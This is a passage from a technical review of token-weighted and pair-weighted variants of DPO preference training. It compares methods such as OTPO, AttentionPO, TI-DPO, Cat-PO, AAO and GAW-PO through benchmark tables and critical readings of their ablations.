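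Only image relevance emphasises both colours, and it does so only if "red" actually scores low. It also gives a shared word different weights in the two responses, even though the word has the same context, and so roughly the same score, in both. The word's net weight is 2 tanh(s) − 1, which is negative for any score below 0.55. Training would therefore lower the probability of "a" in a correct opening. This matters because Zheng and colleagues train on Yu and colleagues' corrected pairs, in which the two responses share long stretches of text.

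OTPO makes more sense for independently written responses, where the shared content appears in different words and doesn't cancel. In Li and colleagues' example, the chosen answer begins "The capital of France is Paris", and the rejected one says "That's Paris, I guess" before listing writers born there. OTPO gives the words of the direct answer weights above 1.5 and the extra details weights below 0.7. Li and colleagues also replaced each word of the chosen answer with padding and recorded how far a separate reward model's score fell. These drops correlated with OTPO's weights at 0.76. So the heavily weighted words do make the answer good, but both answers name Paris, so naming it cannot be why one of them won.

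### Judged chat quality and response length

OTPO and AttentionPO report their main gains on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if the two answers were equally long.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the preference pair. They then took OTPO apart:

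| Weights | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 |
| Plain DPO | 48.1 | 51.5 | 2,168 |
| Uniform, equal totals | 52.6 | 46.4 | 1,796 |
| OTPO | 53.4 | 47.6 | 1,791 |
| OTPO, totals not equalised | 48.5 | 52.1 | 2,167 |

The uniform run gives every token in a response the same weight and only makes the two responses' total weights equal. It achieves 85% of OTPO's length-controlled gain over DPO. The run in the last row uses semantic matching without equal totals, and it scores almost the same as plain DPO. Matching therefore adds between 0.4 and 0.8 points, or three to six of AlpacaEval's 805 requests. The rest of OTPO's gain comes from a length correction that doesn't require estimating which tokens matter.

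It is less clear why plain DPO lengthened the answers here. Li and colleagues attribute this to pairs whose chosen response is longer, but in this dataset the chosen response was typically shorter, by a median of 11 tokens.

In five other combinations of model and dataset, OTPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.5 to 3.1 points higher than DPO's, but none of the five had a uniform run for comparison. Huang and colleagues also trained two Llama models with OTPO, using its published settings. OTPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.4 and 2.2 points above DPO's on these models, while its raw win rate was 3.3 points lower on one and unchanged on the other. OTPO's largest reported gain, 8.6 points over the next-best method, was in summarising forum posts, where any summary over 48 words automatically lost.

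Two human annotators rated plain DPO less favourably than the AI judge did. They compared the trained Llama-3-8B models with the untrained one on 50 questions. DPO won 46% of the comparisons for one annotator and 50% for the other, so it did no better than the untrained model, although its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had more than doubled. OTPO won 62% and 64%. The sample is small and the annotators' verdicts agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.37), but the result suggests that users may not notice gains measured by AlpacaEval.

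AttentionPO's gains are larger but vary with the model. Huang and colleagues trained three models: a Llama-3-8B with basic fine-tuning, Meta's Instruct version of Llama-3-8B, and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The Instruct model learned from pairs of its own responses, and the other two from UltraFeedback's original pairs. Arena-Hard is a similar comparison against a different fixed model, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10. Each cell gives plain DPO first, then AttentionPO.

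| Test | Llama, basic | Llama Instruct | Mistral, basic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 22.9 → 21.6 | 49.0 → 60.8 | 18.6 → 22.4 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 17.7 → 20.2 | 44.7 → 58.3 | 14.6 → 19.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 38.5 → 49.7 | 54.0 → 52.1 | 12.5 → 13.9 |
| MT-Bench | 6.54 → 6.52 | 6.73 → 7.19 | 5.85 → 5.36 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that verbosity does not explain AttentionPO's gains, because its answers are no longer than the untrained model's. But a comparison with DPO should use the length of DPO's answers. On Arena-Hard, the basic Llama model's answers averaged 1,157 tokens after AttentionPO and 921 after DPO. Length could explain much of its 11-point gain there, since the length-controlled column shows no corresponding gain. Length cannot explain the Instruct model's 12-point length-controlled gain, and that model's Arena-Hard answers were nearly the same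 length after AttentionPO (553 tokens) as after DPO (533).

Something other than the weights might explain AttentionPO's results. With equal weights, its loss is the same as plain DPO's, so the natural control is a DPO run with the same settings. Huang and colleagues instead compared their models with DPO checkpoints that another team had already released. They tuned β for their own method and evaluated the best checkpoint from each run. They also did not test random or shuffled weights.

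### Whether attention tracks quality

Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average weights. For the basic Llama model's chosen responses, the top ten include "True", "False", "Yes", "No", "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral". This looks suspicious, because a model that has to give a verdict may simply attend to words that resemble verdicts. But these tokens may also be labels from classification tasks, where the label is the whole answer and should get a high weight.

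The list is inconclusive because it partly ranks words by how short their responses are. The weights sum to 1 within each response, so an equal share is 20% in a five-token answer and 0.4% in a response of average length. "True" has an average weight of 12%, about what equal weights would give it in an eight-token answer. In rejected responses, the token "Ye" averages 82%, which suggests answers of only one or two tokens. Multiplying each weight by the response's length, as the loss does, would give a fairer ranking.

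The Instruct model's list has some of the same words, but also "doesn", "wouldn" and "don", the first parts of negations, and "(Note", which opens an aside. A negation can reverse a claim, so it is a plausible place for a decisive error. It's harder to see why opening an aside would often make a response better. Huang and colleagues don't assume that attention explains the verdict, and they cite research showing that attention patterns can change without changing a model's output.

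Their best evidence comes from exchanging weights between models. When the Instruct model trained with the basic model's attention, its length-controlled win rate fell from 60.8 to 48.5, about the same as plain DPO's, and its Arena-Hard score fell to 45.7, well below DPO's. When the basic model trained with the Instruct model's attention, its win rate rose from 21.6 to 27.0 and its Arena-Hard score from 49.7 to 58.2. These runs used the same method with different weights, so the values of the weights matter, and a better judge seems to supply better ones.

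Other variations suggest that the exact weights matter less. The first token rarely matters but receives 8% of the total attention, and leaving that excess in place changed the Instruct model's length-controlled rate by only 0.4 points. The researchers also had the model split each response into parts and rate their importance from 1 to 5. This usually failed because the model could not reproduce the text accurately, which left only about 10,000 of 60,000 pairs usable. Training on those pairs for five passes still gave a length-controlled rate of 58.0 and the best Arena-Hard score of any version, 61.4. Asking the model which parts matter may therefore work about as well as using its attention weights.

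### Gains in accuracy

Maths answers are right or wrong, so scoring them doesn't depend on a judge who may reward style. Yang and colleagues tested TI-DPO on such tasks with two Llama models and a Mistral model. On each model, its average over six benchmarks was 3.6 to 4.9 points above plain DPO's. Across the models, DPO averaged 57.7, TIS-DPO 61.1 and TI-DPO about 62. (The published TI-DPO average is 62.3, but the scores for the individual models give 62.0, just below the 62.1 of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.) TIS-DPO's advantage over DPO was 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, 4.5 on the programming test HumanEval and only 1.2 on GSM8K.

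TI-DPO adds a second loss that pulls a newly generated response towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The gains above therefore combine the effects of the token weights and the second loss. An ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct varies only the weights and includes a comparison with random weights, which the other methods lack. The first column averages the ablation's six categories.

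| Weights | Average | Mathematics | Instruction-following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.0 | 77.7 | 51.5 |
| Random | 55.2 | 77.8 | 55.0 |
| Uniform | 56.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| Sensitivity only | 58.5 | 79.7 | 60.0 |
| Sensitivity and position | 60.7 | 80.7 | 63.5 |

TI-DPO's weights beat uniform weights by four points, and uniform weights beat random ones. Taken at face value, these results are good evidence that choosing the right tokens matters.

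A second experiment by the same team suggests the opposite. They varied λ, which sets the balance between sensitivity and position, and tested the results on GSM8K and on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. With λ = 0, the weights depend only on the position curve, not on the words, and the model scored 79.8 on GSM8K and 80.8 on IFEval. Sensitivity alone gave 80.2 and 81.0, and the usual mix gave 81.0 and 81.9. The scores suggest that these runs used the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for which plain DPO scored 79.0 and 78.0. If so, the position curve alone would account for more than two thirds of the IFEval gain, unless the second loss accounts for it instead.

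The example weights that Yang and colleagues publish also don't fit their formula. In the example, the chosen answer to a question about what to do for a headache recommends "that you seek medical attention promptly and avoid self-medicating". "Promptly" has a weight of 1.00, "seek" 0.93 and "that" 0.02. Because "that" is in the middle of a 16-word sentence, the position curve alone should give it about 3% of the total weight, but it has less than 0.4%. The example probably doesn't show the weights used in training.

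Within individual benchmarks, the average of a sample's five largest weights correlated only weakly with whether the model answered correctly (0.18 to 0.35, over 100 questions per benchmark). Yang and colleagues prove that weights below 1 on unimportant tokens reduce noise in the preference gap, but a weight of 0.5 on every token would also meet that condition, so the proof doesn't establish that the weights identify the important tokens.

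TI-DPO's most encouraging result is that it tolerates wrong labels better than plain DPO. With 40% label noise, its accuracy fell from 73.0 to 68.3, while plain DPO's fell from 69.3 to 60.1. Computing the sensitivities roughly doubles the training time.

TI-DPO's gains did not extend to chat. When Huang and colleagues used it to train Llama models on their preference data, the length-controlled win rates were 9.9 for the basic model and 35.4 for the Instruct model, compared with 9.2 and 33.6 before training and 22.9 and 49.0 with DPO. They tried several values of β and the learning rate but kept the other settings at their defaults, so the poor results may be due to the settings rather than to how TI-DPO defines token importance.

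In one setting, OTPO improved chat scores but made mathematics worse. On the UltraFeedback pairs that gave Llama-3-8B its largest length-controlled gain, OTPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.6% to 70.5%, while plain DPO lowered it only to 75.0%. SamPO, which balances response lengths by dropping tokens at random, lowered it to 70.4%. This suggests that the balancing caused the drop, although SimPO also corrects for length and accuracy with SimPO was 75.1%. In the other three settings where Li and colleagues tested accuracy, OTPO's average over five benchmarks stayed within 0.1 points of DPO's.

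### Relevance to the image

Image relevance has the clearest rationale of the six definitions when the aim is to reduce hallucination. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the 5,733 corrected pairs from Yu and colleagues. The table shows hallucination rates for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AMBER | MMHal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.4 | 61.4 |
| Plain DPO | 27.3 | 58.3 |
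| Cat-PO without its KL penalty | 26.9 | 53.0 |
| Cat-PO | 23.7 | 42.0 |

The full method clearly beats plain DPO, including on the larger LLaVA-1.5 (22.0% against 26.3% on AMBER). General ability did not decline: Cat-PO scored 67.0 on SEED-Bench against 66.4 for DPO, and 70.3 on LLaVA-Bench against 69.1.

However, most of Cat-PO's advantage over DPO depends on its KL penalty, a loss term that penalises any shift in the model's predictions at each token. Without the penalty, the weights lower the AMBER rate by only 0.4 points compared with DPO, whereas the full method lowers it by 3.6. On MMHal-Bench, the weights alone achieve about a third of the full advantage. One explanation is that the weights make correct words in the shared text less likely, as in the sofa example, and the penalty counteracts this. Zheng and colleagues did not include a run of plain DPO with the same penalty, which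 would show how much the weights contribute.

They compared weighting only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens with weighting only the lowest-scoring 30%, and the top tokens gave a much better result on MMHal-Bench. This suggests that the ranking is informative, but the formula also gives larger weights to high-scoring tokens in the chosen response, so the two runs differ in overall strength too. They did not try random or uniform weights.

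The model may also have become more cautious. Zheng and colleagues don't report AMBER's coverage. On POPE, Cat-PO had a precision of 95.2% and an F1 of 84.0, which implies a recall of about 75%. The untrained model had lower precision and higher recall in Alqahtani and colleagues' tests. The test set-ups may differ, but the difference in scores is consistent with the trained model answering "no" more often.

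*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, June 2026) examines where plain DPO's training signal goes. The researchers trained vision-language models with plain DPO, with a method that weights whole pairs by clinical significance, and with their own method. Each model then scored the same correct chest X-ray reports. On the medical words, the DPO model had the highest log-ratio in 14% of reports, the pair-weighted model in 27%, and the model trained with their method in 59%. On the non-medical words, the DPO model had the highest log-ratio most often, in 36% of reports.

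These results come from a three-way comparison, so they don't mean that 14% of DPO's reward falls on medical words. Their own method, FIRE-MPO, trains only on medical phrases, so its win is unsurprising. Still, DPO's pattern fits the complaint that it optimises incidental wording, and is evidence against Rafailov and colleagues' more optimistic view that DPO finds the decisive tokens by itself. The pattern is also a problem for methods like SePO, which use the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model to decide which tokens matter.

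FIRE-MPO creates pairs in which the important words are already known, so it doesn't need to estimate importance. It takes the model's own answer and changes only the medical statements, for example "left lung" to "right lung", and only the changed words enter the preference loss. To tie these words to the image, FIRE-MPO repeats each pair with noise over the relevant part of the scan and the preference reversed. The reversal should stop the model from giving the right answer without evidence, but it trains the model to favour the wrong answer when the evidence is missing, rather than to say that the scan is unclear.

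On HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, FIRE-MPO raised accuracy on SLAKE's open questions about scans from 55.4% with DPO to 61.3%, and the quality score for written X-ray reports from 71.7 to 80.7. On Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 60.3% and the report score from 71.1 to 76.2. Gains on yes-or-no questions were less consistent, and DPO was slightly ahead on one of the two sets for each model.

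FIRE-MPO's KL penalty, which penalises shifts away from the reference model at every token, mattered here too. Removing it lowered the report score by 22.3 points, far more than any other change that Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested. Mask-DPO, which has no such penalty, scored 58.4 on HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports, 13 points below plain DPO, though it scored four points above DPO on Qwen3-VL. A loss concentrated on a few words seems to need something that keeps the probabilities of the other words from shifting.

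## Protecting the correct parts of a rejected response

A response is rarely all good or all bad, so a weighted loss can reduce the weight on the correct words in a rejected response, as well as giving decisive words more weight. Plain DPO penalises the correct steps of a flawed solution along with the mistake. If the model needs those steps for other problems, training could make it worse at mathematics while teaching it to rank solutions better. Lower weights on the correct steps should limit this damage, so weighting might both preserve a model's abilities and correct its errors.

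The error counts for image descriptions are strong evidence that rejected responses contain correct material. It is less clear whether training suppresses this material, or whether suppressing it hurts the model's performance on other tasks.

### How a chosen response loses probability

The best-studied symptom is likelihood displacement, where chosen responses lose probability even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

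Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive how one small step of plain DPO changes the two responses:

change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

The gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities are g_w and g_l. Their inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when raising one response's probability also raises the other's. If it exceeds ‖g_w‖², a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability. For example, with ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 2.25 and an inner product of 1.2, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.2C and the rejected one's by 1.05C, where C is the learning rate times DPO's step factor. The loss still decreases, because the preference gap widens by 0.85C.

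Yuan and colleagues note that Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had observed this fall in *Smaug* (2024) for pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Yuan and colleagues work out where in the response it happens. In the earlier example of the grey and red sofas, the shared opening cancels out, so its probability does not change. "Grey" gains probability, but "sofa" tends to lose it if the model finds "sofa" more likely after "grey" than after "red". In that case, training raises the probability of "sofa" less strongly in the chosen response than it lowers it in the rejected one, and the decrease carries over to the chosen response because the contexts are so similar.

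They checked this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more probable when it was just the label, "Positive" or "Negative". It became less probable when both answers continued with the same words after the label, and the drop was larger when that ending was longer. So DPO suppresses correct words, mainly those that come after the responses diverge.

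For independently written responses, counting the differing words is a poor guide. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback, whereas their own measure, the CHES score, ranked groups of pairs perfectly. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal representations over the positions of each response, then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with representations in place of gradients, and it takes only one pass through the data.

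Displacement can be severe. When Razin and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training data never favoured compliance over refusal.

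### Whether other abilities suffer

Losing refusals is serious, but different from losing skill at mathematics or coding. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often benign for those abilities. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), plain DPO on five public datasets changed OLMo-2-1B's scores very little. Its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was 40.6 before training and between 40.2 and 41.8 afterwards. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was 33.3 before and between 33.0 and 34.1 afterwards. The largest fall on GPQA's science questions was about two points, after training on preferences about code.

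A November 2026 experiment found much larger losses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 549 preference pairs about company filings. The loss included a likelihood term, a multiple of −log π(y_w|x) that keeps the chosen response probable. The term appears to have worked, since the chosen responses kept roughly their original probability and over 96% of the growth in the preference gap came from suppressing the rejected ones. Accuracy over eight runs changed as follows:

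| Task | In the preference data? | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting three fields from a passage | No | −0.6 |
| Writing a call to a software tool | Yes | −3.5 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | No | −30 |

So a model can lose abilities even when the chosen response stays probable. But the 30-point drop may have little to do with suppressing correct content. Most of the pairs favoured long analytical answers over shorter, vaguer ones, while the sorting task requires only a label. If the model simply learned to write at length, protecting the correct words in rejected responses would not help.

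The tool-call task fits the argument better. Each rejected call had the wrong tool name but the right arguments, so training lowered the probability of correct text that followed an error. Accuracy on the task fell slightly, although the data was meant to improve it. Yuan does not attribute the declines to a particular cause and did not train a version without the likelihood term.

### Lower weights for matching words

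*Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), from Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), lowers the weight of words that have a close match in the other response. Li and colleagues argue that such words receive opposite pushes, which confuses training. Their algebra supports the weaker claim that the two pushes nearly cancel when the contexts are similar. The parts that cancel have no effect on training, so only the remainder can do harm, as with "sofa".

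AAO gives each token a score S, based on the highest similarity between its embedding and that of any token in the other response. Two thresholds, a and b, turn the score into a weight:

- **S above a:** (1 − S)²
- **S between b and a:** 1
- **S below b:** 1 + S

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a score of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.04 and a score of 0.2 gives 1.2. A token that resembles nothing in the other response has a score of 0 and a weight of 1, which is oddly less than the weight of a token with a slight match. The published formula for S rescales each token's similarities by their own maximum, which would give every token a score of 1 and a weight of 0, so it cannot be the formula they used. Their description suggests that they rescaled across all pairs of tokens instead.

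These embeddings ignore context, so a word counts as shared wherever it appears. Dutulescu and colleagues give the example of a rejected calculation that uses a wrong "2". The chosen solution contains a "2" elsewhere, so AAO protects the wrong "2".

Li and colleagues report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and include a version of DPO with random token weights:

| Starting model | Plain DPO | Random weights | AAO |
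| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic | 22.5 | 19.1 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.9 | 36.4 | 48.1 |
| Mistral 7B, basic | 20.5 | 17.7 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 30.1 | 36.7 |

Random weights did worse than equal ones in all four cases, so the choice of weights matters. But AAO's gains do not come from the weights alone. A small network learns the thresholds during training, and one of the losses added for this raises the log-probability of the chosen response, so AAO contains a likelihood term too. OTPO also beat DPO on this benchmark, but it gives matching words more weight rather than less, so the two methods probably can't both be right about matching words. Li and colleagues tested chat quality and safety but not mathematics, code or knowledge, so their results don't show whether AAO preserves those abilities.

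Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, also start from the observation that rejected responses can contain correct steps, but they address wrong preference labels. They compare the tokens at the same position in the two responses, ranking each token's probability against the rest of the batch. An unusually probable rejected token opposite an improbable chosen one suggests a wrong label, and PORT is meant to reduce the weight at that position. Both tokens get the same weight, so an opening that is identical in the two responses still cancels. In their theory the weights also average 1, which redistributes the penalty without reducing it overall. They tested PORT only on two sets of preferences about assistant responses, so its effect on other abilities is again unmeasured.

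### Comparing gradients

GAW-PO (October 2026) replaces resemblance with an estimate of interference. If training lowers the probability of a rejected token, how much does it also lower the probability of the chosen response? With token weights w_t, the formula for the chosen response becomes

change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − Σ w_t ⟨g_t, g_w⟩)

where g_t is the gradient of rejected token t. A token with a large positive inner product drags the chosen response down with it, so lowering its weight gives the most protection. Dutulescu and colleagues calculate the weights once, before training:

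1. They attach a small set of extra parameters, about 160 million, to the frozen starting model. These capture the main directions of each weight matrix and serve only to measure gradients, because computing a gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
2. For each pair, they compute a direction that raises the probability of the chosen response. They also average these directions over the whole dataset.
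3. For each rejected token, they take the inner product of its gradient with both the pair's direction and the average direction. The larger of the two is the token's score, s_t.
4. They convert the scores into weights:

w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|)

The maximum is over all tokens in the same rejected response. Training then updates the full model with the DPO loss, using these weights for the rejected tokens and a weight of 1 for every chosen token.

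The pair's own direction determined the score for 79% of tokens. That direction differs from the gradient g_w because Dutulescu and colleagues divide each chosen token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Compared with g_w, this raises the weight of a token with a probability of 0.95 by a factor of 16 relative to a token with a probability of 0.2. The division stops a few surprising words from dominating the direction, but the score then estimates harm to a reweighted version of the chosen response.

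Dividing by the maximum keeps the input to σ between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the largest is at most 2.7 times the smallest. Even the token that conflicts most with the chosen response loses over a quarter of its usual penalty, and a token unrelated to the chosen response has a weight of 0.5. If one token's score is ten times as large as the others', the others all have weights between 0.475 and 0.525. The average weight is 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on the rejected response and varies it fairly modestly between tokens.

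The weights look plausible in the three published examples. In a rejected answer about chemical oxides, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. When an answer treats a gene as a drug, the first part of the gene's name has a high weight and the rest a low one, which avoids penalising text that follows from the error. However, Dutulescu and colleagues selected these examples and did not measure how often high weights fall on real errors.

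### The trial on OLMo 3

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 209,000 preference pairs. They tested each method on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, and averaged the results of three runs. LiveCodeBench in the table is a programming test.

| Training | Average of 11 | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
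| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 31.47 |
| Plain DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 33.26 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 34.08 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 31.55 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 30.88 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 29.76 |

GAW-PO had the best average score and the best score on eight benchmarks. Of the other token-weighted methods, only TIS-DPO beat plain DPO on average. AAO led in chat but did worse than DPO here, although this version used fixed thresholds instead of the learned ones.

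These results only weakly support the idea of preserving abilities. Plain DPO improved the average score on each of the 11 benchmarks, so at these settings there was no measured loss to prevent. GAW-PO, however, lowered the GPQA score by 1.7 points from the starting model, leaving it 3.5 points below DPO's.

Dutulescu and colleagues also trained GAW-PO with a learning rate five times DPO's (0.00001 against 0.000002). DPO's rate was a reasonable choice because it came from the recipe for OLMo 3. But when they later used the higher rate for both methods, the two performed similarly at β = 0.1, the value used for the table. Much of the 0.97-point advantage may therefore come from the learning rate.

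Gains of this size call for caution. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. The test could detect only large differences. If the reported spread of 2.27 points is the standard deviation between runs, a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to be significantly better. The result therefore does not rule out small benefits, but it shows that a one-point lead could easily arise by chance.

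Other token-weighted methods have had mixed results. In the tests described earlier, Mask-DPO raised some scores and lowered others, and OTPO reduced mathematics performance in one setting.

### Training with a much smaller β

The case for GAW-PO is stronger at a lower β, which lets the model move further from the reference. With β = 0.1, a pair's step factor falls to a fifth of its starting value once the preference gap reaches 22. With β = 0.002, the gap must reach 1,100, so training keeps lowering the rejected response's probability for far longer.

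Dutulescu and colleagues ran both DPO and GAW-PO at the higher learning rate, with seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002. Plain DPO did best at about 0.02, then deteriorated sharply, and at 0.002 it had lost almost all of its ability on the benchmarks. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, higher than DPO's best at any β. Its GPQA score also recovered, to 35.04. This is evidence that weights can preserve abilities, but few people would run plain DPO under these conditions. The sweep doesn't show whether DPO would have collapsed at its usual, lower learning rate.

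Two further runs at β = 0.002 tested whether the individual weights matter. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1, averaging about 0.5.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 | BBH | HumanEval+ | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 67.79 | 75.35 | 69.98 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 64.96 | 62.40 | 68.03 |
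| Random | 44.46 | 63.96 | 53.88 | 67.86 |

The uniform weight prevents the collapse and gets about three quarters of GAW-PO's gain over the starting model. Most of the protection therefore comes from shrinking the whole penalty, which doesn't require identifying the correct parts of the response.

The remaining two points favour choosing weights token by token, but over half of that difference comes from HumanEval+, a programming test. Without it, GAW-PO's lead over uniform weights is 1.0 point. The programming gain is also fragile. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single average direction with the averages of two, four or eight clusters of chosen responses, the HumanEval+ score was about 75.6 with four or eight clusters but 63.01 with two, close to the uniform result. This 12-point drop has no obvious explanation.

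The random weights are a less informative control than they seem because they vary much more than GAW-PO's weights, which stay between 0.27 and 0.73. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights among the tokens of each response would be a fairer test.

Calculating the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, while a uniform weight requires no extra compute. Developers can reuse the calculated weights for later runs on the same data, but if they train only once, the total compute is more than two and a half times that of plain DPO.

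### Raising the chosen response or removing pairs instead

The success of the uniform weight has a simple explanation. If every rejected token has the weight w, the bracket in the gradient can be split in two:

g_w − w·g_l = w·(g_w − g_l) + (1 − w)·g_w

With w = 0.489, a training step is about half a plain DPO step and half a step that just makes the chosen response more probable. The uniform weight therefore acts much like a likelihood term. The main difference is that its push on the chosen response fades as the model learns to separate the pair, while the push from an ordinary likelihood term continues. GAW-PO has a similar built-in push, since its weights also average about a half. In the earlier numerical example, with a weight of 0.5, the chosen response rises by 0.4C instead of falling by 0.2C. The rejected response now rises slightly too, by 0.075C, because its penalty is weaker.

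Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPOP, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its original probability. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, the loss is

loss = −log σ(βΔ − λ · max(0, −ℓ_w))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other methods simply add the likelihood term to the DPO loss. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, found that the term prevented collapses and improved general abilities when they trained on groups of good and bad responses. With ordinary pairs, it raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 43.5 to 45.7.

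They also trained the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 7B that GAW-PO starts from. The table shows their results for DPO on pairs with a likelihood term, alongside GAW-PO's results at β = 0.002. AIME is a mathematics competition, and AGIEval is a collection of exams written for people.

| Benchmark | DPO with likelihood term | GAW-PO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 → 25.2 | 5.7 → 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.9 → 25.2 | 6.9 → 17.5 |
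| BBH | 46.0 → 71.5 | 44.4 → 67.8 |
| AGIEval English | 54.1 → 58.8 | 58.5 → 65.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 73.9 → 74.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| GPQA | 32.1 → 33.7 | 31.5 → 35.0 |

DPO with the likelihood term gained more on competition mathematics and BBH, and GAW-PO gained more on the other three tests. The comparison is loose because Leng and colleagues used different responses, corrected for length and could select an earlier checkpoint based on maths scores. Still, large gains from this starting model don't require token weights. Dutulescu and colleagues did not compare GAW-PO with DPO plus a likelihood term, a comparison that would show whether the gradient calculations help enough to justify the extra computation.

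A likelihood term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, which helps only if they are good enough. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the model family of that name, describes a dataset of reasoning responses in which the chosen ones came from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weaker model. Further training on the chosen responses alone lowered every score, but DPO on the pairs raised performance. The developers suspect that the chosen responses were worse than the data the model had already learned from. In such a case, the useful training signal is the contrast between the responses, and a strong likelihood term could work against it. The same concern applies to the implicit push in GAW-PO's weights.

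Removing the pairs that cause displacement avoids this problem. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Both this filter and a likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals, and the filter raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but keeping more brought the problem back, so they had to discard most of the data. They measured only refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on so few pairs would still improve at mathematics or code.

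## Weighting some preference pairs more than others

Razin and colleagues' filter gives 95% of the preference pairs a weight of zero. Other methods keep every pair but give some more weight. They treat all tokens within a pair equally, so they don't need marked errors or an estimate of which words matter. Researchers disagree about how to choose which pairs get more weight.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, favour hard pairs, whose responses are difficult to tell apart, because they think plain DPO learns too much from easy ones. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Groc-PO*, also favour hard pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue instead that very hard pairs do harm, and their method, Selective DPO, leaves them out. *FocalPO* (2025) likewise favours pairs the model can already rank correctly.

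WPO, from Zhou and colleagues, gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to generate. HalluVL-DPO, from Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) in *When Prompts Override Vision*, uses a language model to rate how informative each pair is and weights the pairs accordingly.

| Method | Weight | Where it enters | Pairs it is meant to favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA-DPO | 1 + e, with e from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest) | Multiplies β | Hard pairs |
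| β-DPO | 1 + a(M − M₀) | Multiplies β for a whole batch | Batches with small reward gaps |
| Groc-PO | [1 + α(s − 1)] · (1 − σ(βΔ))^η | Outside the logarithm | Hard pairs and later task stages |
| Pre-DPO | β times the gap that a trained model reached | Margin | Pairs that training can separate |
| Selective DPO | 0 or 1 | Removes pairs | All but the hardest |
| FocalPO | Rises with σ(βΔ) | Outside the logarithm | Pairs already ranked correctly |
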